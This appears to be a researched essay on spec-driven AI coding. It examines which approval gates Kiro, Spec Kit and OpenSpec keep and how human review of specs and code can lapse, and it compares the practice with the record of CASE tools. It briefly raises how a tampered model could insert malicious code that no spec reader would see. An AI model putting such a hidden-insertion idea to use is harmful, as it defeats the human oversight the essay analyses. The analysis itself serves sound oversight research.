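# Specification-first AI coding and human oversight: what the record of CASE and model-driven engineering predicts

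## What specification-first AI coding is and what it asks people to check

In specification-first AI coding, people start with a written document that states what the software must do, and an AI system then writes the code from it. The document is called a specification, or spec. The AI system is a coding agent, which plans, writes, runs and changes code with little step-by-step direction. The industry calls this practice spec-driven development, or SDD. Oversight here means that a person examines work and can reject or correct it before it takes effect. SDD raises the question of what a person has checked when they approve a spec and an agent writes the code.

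At best, the person has checked that the document describes software they want. That check doesn't show that the code does what the document describes. In current tools, the agent usually drafts the document too, so the person is approving an AI system's account of what they meant, expanded from a request that may have been one sentence long.

A spec settles details before any code exists, so that the coding agent doesn't have to guess them. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, gives the example of the request "Add photo sharing to my app", which leaves open the file formats, the size limit, where to store the photos and who may delete them. A spec might allow JPEG or PNG files up to 10MB and let only the uploader delete them. However, Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, found the definition of spec-driven development still in flux and heard people use "spec"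 to mean little more than a detailed prompt.

### One feature, from request to code

Three tools show the range of current practice. Kiro is Amazon's coding environment. Spec Kit is GitHub's open-source toolkit and runs inside other companies' coding agents. GitHub listed 30 integrations in May 2026. OpenSpec, from the developer group Fission-AI, is also open source and works with many agents. All three tools produce Markdown documents, which are plain text files with light formatting.

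*Using specifications for complex work*, a tutorial in Kiro's documentation, uses the small example of a game whose login page has no "Forgot Password" link. The login service sends reset emails only to verified addresses, so the game also needs email verification. The developer types one sentence asking for a specification that covers both password reset and email verification.

The agent drafts everything after that, starting with a requirements document made up of user stories (short statements of who wants what, and why) and acceptance criteria, the conditions that decide whether finished work is accepted. The criteria follow a fixed pattern, WHEN something happens THE SYSTEM SHALL respond in a stated way. In one example from Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*, when a user submits an email that already exists, the system shall display the error "Email already registered". On the same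 page, the person's tasks at this stage are to review the requirements for completeness, add missing scenarios and edge cases, and confirm. In the tutorial, the developer may write detailed feedback after reading or simply type "LGTM", programmers' shorthand for "looks good to me".

The agent then writes a design document that fits the requirements to the existing code and sets out components, data and error handling. The document may contain code snippets, but the tutorial advises the reader not to worry about them too much, since the final code may differ. The developer again comments or types LGTM. Then the agent breaks the design into a task list, often with the tests at the end, and the developer approves a third time. The developer clicks "Start Task" only after this approval, and the agent then writes code and tests, one task at a time. The tutorial warns at this step that the developer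 will probably still need to review and test the code, even for tasks marked as completed.

A developer could therefore complete the sequence by typing one sentence and then a four-letter reply three times. The chat would look the same even if the developer had spent an hour on each document.

### Where the tools stop and wait

*Spec-driven development with AI*, GitHub's launch post for Spec Kit, described the division of labour this way: "The AI generates the artifacts; you ensure they're right." It set out four phases (specify, plan, tasks, implement), told developers to fully validate the result of each phase before moving on, and said they would review the code in small, focused changes.

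The automated workflow that now ships with the toolkit requires less checking. GitHub's *Workflows* describes two gates in the built-in "Full SDD Cycle", where the run pauses for a person to approve or reject the work. One comes after the spec and the other after the plan, which is Spec Kit's name for the design. A rejection ends the run. After the second approval, the agent writes the task list and then the code without another gate. Both gates print a one-line instruction to review the document. Spec Kit gates can also display a file, but the built-in ones don't use that setting, so the reviewer has to open the document separately.

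Teams can change this setup by adding a gate after the code or adding a machine check. They can also remove gates. One worked example in the documentation, "skip-plan-review", replaces the plan gate with a command that needs no person. Teams can also supply the word "approve" in advance, so that a gate set up to accept it passes automatically.

Kiro's standard flow has three approvals, but a newer mode has none. Kiro's *Quick Spec* describes a session in which the developer answers clarifying questions, the agent writes all three documents in one pass, and the developer is then shown the task list. The page recommends this mode for familiar features and prototypes, and the standard flow for compliance-sensitive and high-stakes work. Sharma announced the mode, under an earlier name, in *Specs just got faster (and smarter)*, and gave as the reason that step-by-step approval can feel like more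 process than a problem requires.

Fission-AI's *OpenSpec* promises that people and AI will "agree before you build". It then shows one command that drafts the proposal, specs, design and task list together and ends with a notice that implementation can start. A person has to type the next command and can read the documents first, but nothing requires them to. OpenSpec's *OPSX Workflow* describes the dependencies between documents as "enablers, not gates", and the software counts a document as done once its file exists, whether or not anyone has approved it. OpenSpec also has a command for checking the code against the documents, but it is not in the default set.

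| What the agent produces | Spec Kit, built-in workflow | Kiro, standard flow | Kiro, Quick Spec | OpenSpec, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Approve or reject | Approve | No stop | No stop |
| Design or plan | Approve or reject | Approve | No stop | No stop |
| Task list | No stop | Approve | Person starts the work | Person starts the work |
| Code and tests | No stop | Review advised | Review advised | Optional check by the agent |

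The tools are moving towards fewer stops. Kiro added a mode without them, and OpenSpec replaced a workflow whose phases enforced an order. The makers' instructions establish only what a tool permits or recommends. A team can still choose to read every line in OpenSpec, or give all three of Kiro's approvals without reading carefully. Many teams will also have ordinary code review later, which none of these workflows removes.

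### Three levels, and what each leaves a person to read

How much the document matters depends on what happens to it afterwards. Böckeler sorted the tools into three levels, and Piskala later defined each more fully.

In spec-first work, the spec serves one task, and a person reads it once, before the code exists. The team may then discard it or let it go out of date, and anyone who wants to know what the software does reads the code. Someone reading the code can still catch a mistake that the spec's reader missed.

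Spec-anchored work keeps the spec and updates it with every change in behaviour. This adds reading, because someone has to review the changes to both the spec and the code and know whether the two still agree. Piskala would leave much of that last check to automated tests derived from the spec. OpenSpec is built for this level. When developers finish a change, they archive it and can merge its requirements into a standing set of specs. Kiro and Spec Kit are harder to classify. Kiro's tutorial tells developers to store their specs beside the code as a guide for later, but Böckeler found no account of how to use a spec across several tasks. GitHub described specs as living artifacts, but when Böckeler tried Spec Kit, it opened a new branch (a separate line of work in the project's history) for each spec. She took that to mean that a spec lasts only as long as its change request.

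At the third level, spec-as-source, people edit only the spec, and the machine regenerates the code from it. Nobody needs to open the code, so a human reader can contribute to oversight only through the spec. Some industries already work this way. Piskala's example is car-making, where engineers build control algorithms as models in a program called Simulink, test them by simulation, and generate certified C code that nobody edits by hand. He considers the approach practical only where people have established grounds to trust the generator.

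The start-up Tessl made the most ambitious attempt to bring this to general software. Its Framework, which Böckeler tried in a private beta in September 2025, generated one code file from each spec, with a comment at the top telling people not to edit it. When she generated code several times from the same spec, the results differed, and she had to make the spec more and more specific to get consistent code. Tessl also had to accommodate people who edited the code anyway. Its *Changelog* lists a command for marking such edits as intentional, so that the tool would stop flagging a mismatch.

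In a release dated November 27, 2025, Tessl paused work on the Framework and removed it from its main tool to concentrate on its registry and on integration with agents. The company now sells ways to build, test and distribute "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions for agents. Its later releases also include a command that estimates the risk of a code change and decides whether a human needs to review it. So the firm that went furthest towards having people read only specs has returned to code review. One start-up's change of plan is weak evidence against the method, especially since Tessl attributed the pause to a shift of focus and its release notes report no test in which the method failed. Still, none of the other three tools requires users to give up editing code.

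### Two different checks

Verification means checking that the code meets the specification. Validation means checking that the specification describes what people want. Kiro's sample requirement about duplicate email addresses shows how either check can fail while the other succeeds.

Suppose the owner of a site wants one account per email address, and the spec correctly states this requirement. The agent writes code that treats capital and lowercase letters as different, so someone can open two accounts with Ana@example.com and ana@example.com. This is a failure of verification because the code doesn't meet the spec, and a person couldn't find the error by reading the spec alone.

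Now suppose the code correctly displays "Email already registered", as the spec requires, and passes every test. Anyone can then enter email addresses and learn which ones have accounts. That may not matter much for a game, but for a clinic or a dating site it leaks private information, and the owner would have removed the requirement if anyone had pointed this out. This is a failure of validation. Tests that the agent derives from the spec cannot expose it, because they check the code against the faulty requirement.

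The tools' vocabulary blurs the distinction between verification and validation. The last of the seven lifecycle steps in Microsoft's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) is called "Validate", but it consists of verifying that the output matches the spec. Piskala's final phase has the same name and is mainly the same check, though it also includes acceptance testing by the people who wanted the software, which is validation. Most validation has to happen earlier, at the requirements stage. GitHub's launch post includes the right question for that stage, "Does the spec capture what you actually want to build?", which only the person at the gate or someone that person consults can answer. Kiro's documentation suggests taking requirements back to the customer or the product manager.

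Machines can, in principle, do much of the verification. Validation depends on knowing what people want, and someone who approves a specification without reading it provides no information about that.

### Earlier attempts to work above the code

Moving people's attention from code to a higher-level description is an old ambition. In the 1980s and 1990s, computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools let people design systems in diagrams. Some also generated code from the diagrams, so that analysts could in theory work on the design without having to program.

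Model-driven engineering, or MDE, makes structured models the main artifact and generates code from them by fixed rules. Böckeler worked on several such projects early in her career. She thinks MDE never became widely used for business applications because the models were at an awkward level of abstraction and added too much overhead.

Today's tools are only partly comparable to the older ones. A model-driven generator produces the same code each time it receives the same model, but a coding agent may not. Software could also check that models in a strict notation were complete and consistent, which is much harder with ordinary prose. However, nobody now has to learn a modelling language or build a generator, which took a large part of the effort in the older approach. Böckeler worries that the higher levels of SDD could combine the inflexibility of the models with the unpredictability of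 the agents. The older record should be most informative about what depends on people: whether they keep a description up to date, whether they can follow it, and whether they keep working in it once they can edit the code directly. It is less informative about how faithfully a language model turns prose into code.

### Four questions that evidence can answer

Whether oversight is moving onto specifications, and whether it works there, is too broad to settle at once. It divides into four narrower questions.

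Microsoft reports that with SDD more time goes into clarifying intent and planning up front, but its post gives no hours. Useful evidence on whether effort moves to specifications would show where people spend their time and which files they change. If people write a quick spec and then do their real checking in the code, oversight has not moved much.

Approving a specification is weak evidence of having read it, and there can be a lot to read. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix one small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit gave her so many repetitive files that she concluded, "I'd rather review code than all these markdown files." GitHub conceded in its launch post that reading walls of text can be tedious.

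Even a careful reader can miss errors in a specification. Sharma points out that two requirements may each make sense but be impossible to satisfy together, and that "Remove the record" might mean erasing it permanently or only hiding it. Omissions are probably harder to catch, since there is no faulty sentence to notice. Measuring how often readers catch errors requires experiments in which the researchers know what is wrong with a document and count how many readers find it.

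The code can stop matching the specification in two ways. In implementation drift, the agent departs from the specification while writing the code. Böckeler saw this happen with Spec Kit, when the agent mistook its own research notes on existing classes for new requirements and built the classes again. In specification decay, the code changes later and nobody updates the specification. Decay does little harm in spec-first work, where nobody relies on the old specification, but a great deal in spec-anchored work, where people do. Spec-as-source would end decay if people never edited the code, but the agent could still drift, and nobody would be reading the code to notice.

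## Arguments for and against checking the specification instead of the code

The case for reading specifications instead of code usually starts from the history of compilers. Programmers once wrote assembly language, which spells out a processor's instructions one by one. Once compilers were good enough at translating higher-level languages such as C++ into those instructions, most programmers stopped both writing and reading assembly. Haldar argues in *LLMs are compilers* that people should think of a large language model (LLM) as another compiler, with English as its source language. The Amazon engineer Marc Brooker opens *Kiro and the future of AI spec-driven software development* with the same history. If the comparison is right, reading generated code will eventually seem as odd as reading assembly does now.

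In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) argues that reviewers should audit the specification rather than every line of the code. He had an LLM write a 926-word specification for a small coding agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned it into a working Python program from a one-line prompt. Given the same specification, that program then produced a second working version of itself. Monperrus concludes that the code is disposable and that engineers should keep, improve and review the specification. An engineer can read 926 words in under five minutes, and Monperrus recommends keeping specifications below 1,500 words. He also points out that an error in the specification spreads to every program generated from it, in any programming language.

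That last point is a good reason to read the specification but a weaker reason to stop reading the code, because each time an agent generates a program, it can add new errors that aren't in the specification. Monperrus checked both generated programs against the specification by hand, so his experiment shows that an agent can regenerate a small program from a short specification, but it doesn't test whether reading only the specification would have been enough.

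Monperrus also raises a security problem that reading the specification cannot solve. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler could insert malicious code into the programs it compiled, including new versions of itself, without leaving a trace in any source file. A tampered model could do the same to the programs it generates. Monperrus recommends keeping the model version fixed and logging every run. That would help an investigator afterwards, but someone reading the specification still wouldn't see the malicious code.

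### How far the compiler comparison holds

Programmers did not trust compilers at first. According to O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, early compilers had bugs, and assembly remained the "court of last resort" for finding out why a program failed. Agents may also become reliable, so their mistakes today don't refute the comparison with compilers. The guarantees of a reliable compiler matter more to the comparison than those mistakes do.

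A programming language's definition fixes what each program does, except in some cases that it leaves open. The compiler can choose where to store values and how to order instructions, but each choice must preserve the defined behaviour. A person who checks the source therefore learns something about every machine program the compiler might produce.

An agent's choices can change what the program does. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the example of the request "add error handling to this function". The model might catch exceptions, check the inputs, return error codes or write to a log. Each is a fair response to the request but produces a different program.

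*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses an even smaller example, a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], the program could keep one copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4], or remove every number that appears more than once and return [1,3,4]. A typical LLM writes a one-line function for the first reading, which is wrong if the user meant the second.

Someone who approves that request as a specification approves both programs, and so settles only what the two have in common: every number in the output comes from the input, no number appears in the output twice, and any number that appeared once in the input is still there. The agent will decide whether to keep the 2. In general, approving a specification assures a property of the software only if every program that satisfies the specification has that property. By running the function on this list, a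 reviewer would see at once which reading the agent had chosen, but rereading the request would not show it.

Much of the public argument has been about repeatability instead. Fowler, in *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, notes that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get the same bugs, whereas a stored prompt doesn't guarantee the same behaviour each time. Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, answers that engineering has always combined unreliable components. This is a fair reply, since a team can run an agent several times and keep a version that passes its checks. But repeatability wouldn't solve the problem in the duplicates example, because an agent that always returned [1,2,3,4] would still be wrong for the user who wanted [1,3,4].

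Compilers have bugs too, but Aaron Eline points out that their developers can find the fault in the source code, repair it and add a test to catch it if it returns. When an LLM translates badly, nobody can trace the error to particular weights (the learned numbers inside the model) and correct them. A team can still repair its own code and add a test, but that protects only one project, while a compiler fix protects everyone who uses the compiler.

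Researchers have found a way to make the comparison hold, with much stricter specifications than today's SDD tools use. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, present a language in which people write only formal specifications, which have an exact meaning that a machine can check code against. An LLM writes the code and must prove that it meets the specification. It must also prove that the specification is unambiguous. If q(x, o) means that the specification allows output o for input x, the requirement for every permitted x is:

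q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂) together imply o₁ = o₂

A further proof shows that at least one output exists, so each input has exactly one right answer. Conventional software checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust the LLM to get them right. "Remove duplicates" would fail this test until the programmer chose one interpretation and specified the order of the output. After that, nobody would need to read the code to know what it returns.

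Two AI models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT 6 Astra, each completed every proof for three test programs. For an 81-line specification of a compression program, Claude Fable 5.1 took more than six hours and cost an estimated $236, while GPT 6 Astra took 23 minutes and cost about $9. The proofs cover only a program's outputs, so verified code can still be slow or leak a secret key through the time it takes to run. Kiro, Spec Kit and OpenSpec offer no comparable guarantee for their Markdown documents, because ordinary prose is not exact enough to prove code against.

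### Sound and complete specifications, and who can judge them

A specification can fail the user by rejecting correct behaviour, which makes it unsound, or by accepting incorrect behaviour, which makes it incomplete. "Correct" here means what the user wants. For example, if the user wants duplicates removed and the original order kept, a specification that requires sorted output is unsound because it rejects right answers.

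Completeness is harder to achieve, even for an expert trying to make a request precise. Lahiri gives a postcondition, a formal statement of what must be true when a function finishes, for the second reading of "remove duplicates". It requires that every number in the result appear exactly once in the input, and that every number that appears exactly once in the input be in the result. This separates the two readings by accepting [1,3,4] and rejecting [1,2,3,4]. But neither requirement limits the order of the result or how often a number may appear in it, so the postcondition also accepts [4,3,1] and even [1,1,3,4], which nobody would want.

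Lahiri also gives the example of a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear in the result twice. An empty list meets both conditions, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass verification. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". The right answer meets both conditions too, which may be why it was easy to overlook the missing third condition, that the result must include every shared element.

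Proving a specification unambiguous doesn't remove this problem. A Djinnlang programmer could specify either [1,2,3,4] or [1,3,4] and prove the specification unambiguous, but the proof wouldn't show which one the user meant. Lahiri claims more generally that a specification has no oracle, or source of right answers, except the user. Developers can test code against a specification, but they need the user to check the specification itself.

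When software has to follow a law or a published standard, someone other than the user can check the specification against that text. Most features have no such text, so the user has to judge whether the specification is right. Software can make this easier by finding an input on which plausible programs give different outputs and asking the user which one is correct. For example, it could ask whether the lists [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] share [2] or [2,2].

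Brooker (2025) argues in *On the success of 'natural language programming'* that conversation resolves most of the ambiguity. He says that almost all programs began as requests in ordinary language, and that developers clarified them by asking, for instance, whether a "daily average" meant the mean or the median. LLMs bring the computer into that conversation, which is meant to take several rounds of correction. People often find out what they want by trying a version of it, and *Conversation*, a discussion published on Martin Fowler's website, likewise says that "the first spec is at best a hypothesis".

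Brooker concedes that it may not be obvious when the current answer is wrong and needs another round. A user can correct the agent many times, but only by examining what it returns. Replying "LGTM" ("looks good to me") without doing so ends the conversation before the user has checked whether the answer is right.

### Whether a precise specification is as long as the code

If a specification has to settle everything the program does, it might become as long and as hard to read as the program, and reviewers would gain nothing by switching. This objection is much older than coding agents. In the late 1970s, Dijkstra questioned whether people would have less to do if machines took instructions in human languages. He argued in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* that moving the boundary between person and machine can create more work on both sides. He valued formal notation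 because a few simple rules exclude nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary prose.

Sceptics also drew on the history of "automatic programming". In the 1940s, the phrase meant having a machine punch the holes in a paper tape, and later it meant Fortran. Each time, what people called a specification turned out to be a program in a higher-level language. Critics in the 1980s expected this to continue, because in most cases a person would have to specify the method of solution, and describing a method in full is programming. They also thought deciding what to build was the hardest part of the job, so easier ways of expressing that decision could save only a limited amount of work.

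Gonzalez (2026), in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, applied the argument to a recent example, OpenAI's Symphony, a program that manages coding agents. OpenAI published a specification for Symphony and invited people to have their own agents build it in any language. Much of the specification reads like code. It lists the fields of stored records, gives a formula for how long to wait before retrying a failed task, and includes long passages of pseudocode, program-like text that no machine runs directly. It was still not precise enough when Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in the language Haskell. The resulting program had several bugs, and after Gonzalez prompted Claude to fix them, the program made no progress on a sample task that asked only for a blank repository.

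This was one attempt in a less common language, with an agent from early 2026, so it is weak evidence of how often such builds fail now. Gonzalez also reports that the specification was one sixth the size of OpenAI's own implementation, which complicates the argument because a reviewer would have much less to read if reading the specification were enough. Gonzalez replies that a reliable specification would have to be longer, perhaps so long that the reviewer would have no less to read.

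Djinnlang is a better test because its specifications provably determine every output. Henniger and colleagues counted the non-blank, non-comment lines in the specifications and in the verified programs that the two models wrote. Each model wrote a first version of each program and then a faster one.

| Program | Specification | Shortest verified code | Longest verified code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | 76 | 448 |
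| Compression program | 81 | 72 | 545 |
| Interpreter for a small programming language | 166 | 187 | 1,440 |

The sceptics are about right if the specifications are compared with the shortest code, because they are barely shorter and in one case longer. The largest program, Djinnlang's own translator, shows the same pattern, with 4,088 lines of specification and 4,715 of code, though its specification deliberately repeats itself. But the shortest programs were also very slow. The specifications are between six and nine times shorter than the longest versions, all of which had been through a round of speed improvements. Specifying every output therefore takes roughly as much text as the plainest program that produces it, and the saving comes from leaving out how to do the work quickly. These are formal specifications of three small programs and one larger one, so the ratios may not carry over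 to business software or to specifications written in prose.

The main reply to the length argument is that hardly anyone needs to specify every output. In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, the programmer Hillel Wayne describes a specification as a set of possible programs and code as one member of that set. His example is a businessperson who wants a textbox on a website that converts miles to kilometres. The request leaves open which web framework to use, where the answer appears, and whether a mile is 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609 kilometres. This specification is far from complete, but it is sufficient if the businessperson would be happy with any reasonable version.

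This seems right, and it explains why short specifications often work. But it is hard for a reader to know that a specification is sufficient, because they have to decide that all the programs it allows would be acceptable without having seen them. Using 1.6 instead of 1.609 kilometres per mile makes no difference to someone planning a drive, but it makes a 26.2-mile marathon course more than 200 metres short. If the specification leaves out a detail like this, the reader has no sentence to prompt them to consider whether it matters to a particular user.

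Brooker has a similar view. He thinks most programs don't need precision, and developers can return to formal notation for the parts that do. English prose wasn't precise enough for Paxos, a method by which several computers agree on a value, and he says the ambiguity of a published description led directly to a common bug in implementations. Lahiri also favours partial specifications, but would use them for the places where different LLMs are likely to write programs that behave differently. That would keep the document short and use the reader's attention well, but the agent would still make many decisions that no person had reviewed. This is acceptable only if someone has correctly judged that those decisions don't matter.

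### One misreading can pass every check

In the workflows of Kiro and Spec Kit, the same agent can write the specification, the code and the tests. Suppose a user types "remove duplicates" and wants every number that appears more than once removed entirely. The agent reads the request differently and drafts this acceptance criterion: WHEN a list contains repeated numbers THE SYSTEM SHALL keep one copy of each. It then writes code that returns [1,2,3,4] and a test that expects the same output. The test passes, and a second agent that compares the code with the specification finds no mismatch because both keep one copy of each number. The user's best chance to catch the mistake was to read the criterion.

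Extra checks help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If each check misses a certain kind of error one time in ten, three independent checks would all miss it one time in a thousand. But if all three depend on the same misreading, the error still gets through one time in ten. The agreement between the documents can even mislead people. O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* warns that when an agent faithfully carries out a flawed specification, the failure is harder to diagnose, because the code looks coherent and may pass the checks it was given.

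Monperrus proposes giving the specification to two engineers or two independent LLMs and comparing what their programs do. If the programs differ, the specification has a gap. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has none, because two models may share the same tendencies. Both might well take "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each value, since that is the typical response. An example that the user writes before the agent has drafted anything is more independent than either model. One such example, [1,2,3,2,4] giving [1,3,4], takes a few seconds to write, and the agent's code would fail it.

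A human developer and tester can also misread a vague requirement in the same way. But they usually bring different experience to it, and either of them may notice that it is unclear and ask about it.

### What automation leaves for the reviewer

Concern about people who check automated work goes back at least to *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Its author, Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied the control of industrial processes, argued that automation may expand the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes her point that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder.

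Writing code forces a programmer to decide what happens when a list is empty or a payment fails halfway, because the program has to do something. Stack Overflow's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* (2026), a version of the O'Reilly essay, describes the cost of implementation as "a crude forcing function" for such decisions. Once an agent writes both the code and the specification, the reviewer has to notice unanswered questions in a finished document without having done the work that used to raise them. Gonzalez similarly complains that people once wrote specifications to think slowly about a project, and that a team that adopts them to deliver faster is unlikely to do that thinking.

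The reviewer also needs to remain skilled. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts Bainbridge's observation that monitoring an automated system takes skill. A reviewer who has spent years handling failed payments in code will probably look for that case in a specification, but it is less clear that someone who has only approved specifications would.

The comparison with industrial control is limited because an operator may have to take over a running plant within minutes, while the reader of a specification can take an afternoon, ask a colleague or run a prototype. Bainbridge's argument is a good reason to expect the remaining work to be harder than it looks, but we need experiments to find out how many errors reviewers will miss.

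### Whether language models remove the costs that sank model-driven engineering

Böckeler considers writing a specification first valuable in many situations. But she worries that spec-as-source work, and to a lesser degree spec-anchored work, might combine the inflexibility of model-driven engineering with the non-determinism of LLMs. Her experience with Tessl's Framework, where she had to keep adding detail to get consistent code, suggests how this might happen. Each added detail leaves the agent fewer choices, but people have to read it and update it later. Shorter specifications need less upkeep but allow more variation in the code, and Böckeler fears that teams will write detailed ones and still get code that varies.

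The counter-claim is that LLMs remove the burdens that made MDE fail. Böckeler accepts this for modelling languages and custom code generators. An agent can also rewrite a long specification in minutes, so keeping it current may take much less work than maintaining MDE models did. In *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, Brooker (2026) rejects the idea that spec-driven development means fixing everything in advance, as in "waterfall" development. A team that revises its specification after every trial may avoid much of the inflexibility.

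This reply is much more convincing about the effort of writing than about the effort of reading, since an agent that can redraft a document in minutes gives people more text to check, and they don't read any faster than they did in the 1990s. Whether the old problems return depends largely on why the older methods failed. If the main obstacles were awkward notations and expensive generators, LLMs have removed most of them, but if people struggled mainly to understand a second description of the software and keep it consistent with the code, they are likely to have the same trouble again.

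## Surveys and audits of CASE tools, 1985 to 1997

CASE vendors offered much the same thing that spec-as-source development offers today. *CASE Market and Opportunities, 1988-1993* (1988), a report by the market research firm INPUT, described tools that let people build a system without writing code, so that "Developing a system becomes purely a specification process." Five years later, many firms had bought such tools, but few used them for most of their work.

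### What a CASE tool did

An analyst designing an ordering system might start by drawing a diagram in which an order passes from the customer to billing and then to the warehouse. A central dictionary, or repository, stored the definition of each item in the diagram, such as the customer number and the products in an order. A checking program looked for gaps and contradictions, such as a delivery address that the warehouse needed but no earlier step supplied. In some products, a code generator turned the finished design into a program, typically in COBOL, a language for business software.

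The trade called the drawing and analysis tools "upper" or front-end CASE and the code generators "lower" or back-end CASE. Integrated CASE, or I-CASE, joined the two. Most buyers began with the drawing tools, which INPUT estimated made up at least 60% of the US market in 1987. Programmers at a firm with only a front-end tool still had to write the code by hand from the diagrams.

### The forecast and the market

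In *The Benefits of CASE*, a paper for clients of the British consultancy Butler Cox, Jones (1991) reports that sellers' claims ranged from tenfold gains in productivity to software with no errors.

INPUT put the US CASE market at $215 million in 1988 and forecast $1.42 billion for 1993, or growth of 46% a year. Software products accounted for $1.28 billion of the forecast, and training and consulting for the rest. In March 1993, in *CASE: Down or Downsized?*, INPUT expected product sales of about $600 million for that year, less than half of what it had forecast for products. The firm left project management tools out of the later count, so the forecast was somewhat less wrong than this comparison suggests. The $600 million was also more than three times the 1988 product sales of about $180 million.

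In 1988, INPUT interviewed 100 directors of systems development in large organisations and found that 24% were using CASE tools, almost all of them on one or two pilot projects. A leading vendor of design tools said that 70% of its clients were still experimenting and only 10% had put the product into general use. INPUT nevertheless assumed in its forecast that front-end tools would reach 60% to 70% of their potential market by 1993. It seems to have treated the pilots as the beginning of general adoption, but many never led to wider use.

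### How much people used the tools they bought

For *Promise and problems*, Howard and Rai (1993) wrote to 2,740 information systems departments in the United States. Among those that replied, buying CASE was very common but using it every day was rare. Respondents used diagramming aids most and reverse engineering tools, which recover a design from existing code, least.

Jones found a similar gap. Of the Butler Cox clients who answered his survey, 88% made some use of CASE, but the tools supported only 27% of their development work. He also cites a survey of 300 American organisations in which 80% used CASE, but for only 10% of the work. An organisation can therefore count as an adopter while doing 90% of its development without the tools.

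INPUT looked more closely at 54 departments that used products from two leading vendors. Only about one firm in five had most of its developers using the tool. Over half of the departments described themselves as at least partly in a research and development phase with CASE. Most also said they used it for most new projects, but new development took only 10% to 20% of the effort in many organisations, and the projects that used CASE tended to be small.

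In another survey of American systems departments, only about 13% used CASE. The researchers wrote to 1,560 senior executives and received 350 usable replies. They first state that 46 of the departments used CASE and 304 did not, but later they label the 304 as adopters. The first version must be right, because they also report that 43.42% of non-adopters had ten or fewer systems staff. That is 132 out of 304, and no whole number out of 46 gives the same percentage. On average, the 46 users applied CASE to about 60% of the development tasks on the researchers' list, usually in only a few projects.

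Estimates of adoption run from 13% to 88%, depending on whom the researchers asked and what they counted as use. Butler Cox's clients were paying for advice on development productivity, so they were more likely than most to have tried the tools. According to *Reuse and Productivity in Computer-Aided Software Engineering* (1991), many firms had not begun to measure the effect of CASE. The researcher Juhani Iivari complained in 1996 that studies of CASE lacked common measures of its results. Even so, the surveys that asked about depth of use all found that it was shallow.

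### Where the 70% and 80% figures came from

*How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (Kemerer, 1992) reports a study in which, one year after introduction, 70% of CASE tools and techniques were never used, 25% were used by only one group, and 5% were widely used but below capacity.

Kemerer doesn't name the study. The only reference in that paragraph is to his own working paper of November 1991, and the article gives no sample size, country or date. The figure is also a share of tools and techniques, so it doesn't mean that 70% of organisations gave up on CASE. For example, a firm that bought ten tools and relied on three would fit it.

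The 80% figure comes from an audit by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. The Defense Department planned to supply I-CASE tools to all its software teams under a contract that could exceed $1 billion. GAO's *Defense Is Not Ready to Implement I-CASE Departmentwide* (1993) called the plan risky and premature, and told senators that experts estimated CASE failed in 80% of the organisations that introduced it.

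GAO took this 80% estimate from an October 1992 Defense Department briefing, which attributed it to unnamed industry experts. The audit gives neither the experts' method nor their definition of failure, so nobody can check the figure. Failure might have included an abandoned tool, a late project or a disappointing return. The briefing blamed poor integration between tools, inadequate training and a lack of standards or methods.

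Neither number should be used as a measured failure rate, and the rate of abandonment remains unknown. The closest direct evidence is INPUT's finding that about a fifth of one vendor's customers admitted to having "shelfware", software that a firm has bought but doesn't use. The share was probably higher across the whole market, because INPUT interviewed only departments still using CASE products.

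### Effects on productivity and quality

GAO found little evidence that CASE improved quality or productivity. Its auditors interviewed vendors, consultants and academics and read earlier reports, but did not measure any projects. One of those reports was a 1991 study by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, in which some organisations reported large gains and others few. A 1992 article in *IEEE Spectrum* reported that no vendor had published a controlled study to support its claims.

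GAO found that evidence was missing, and said this did not mean the tools couldn't work. The Defense Department objected that the literature documented many gains. It also planned 28 pilot projects to promote I-CASE by showing early successes. An official told the auditors that the department had not designed the pilots as tests because it expected I-CASE to work. In May 1993, shortly before GAO published its audit, the Deputy Secretary of Defense limited purchases to what the pilots needed.

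Jones had better data, from a Butler Cox database of completed projects. He compared 320 projects that used CASE with 507 that did not. He measured output in function points, a unit for how much a program does for its users regardless of how many lines of code it takes.

| Tools used | Projects | Function points per person-month, against projects without CASE | Errors, against projects without CASE |
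|---|---|---|---|
| Any CASE tool | 320 | Nearly 10% fewer | About 10% fewer |
| Analyst workbenches (drawing and design) alone | 8 | About 25% fewer | Too few reports to judge |
| Programmer workbenches | 140 | Fewer | Close to average |
| Code generators | 30 | About 55% more | 35% fewer per function point, in 14 projects |

Overall, teams that used CASE were slightly less productive, and their software was slightly more reliable. They spent nearly 25% more effort on functional design, the stage of deciding what the system will do. Jones took this to mean that front-end tools made analysis and design more laborious.

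Code generators were the clear success. The systems built with them had about as many lines of code as the others but did nearly twice as much. However, the tools were not assigned at random, so teams may have chosen generators for projects that suited them. The error figure is based on only 14 projects. Some real benefit is still likely, because the gain is large and has a simple explanation. The generators wrote code that programmers would otherwise have written.

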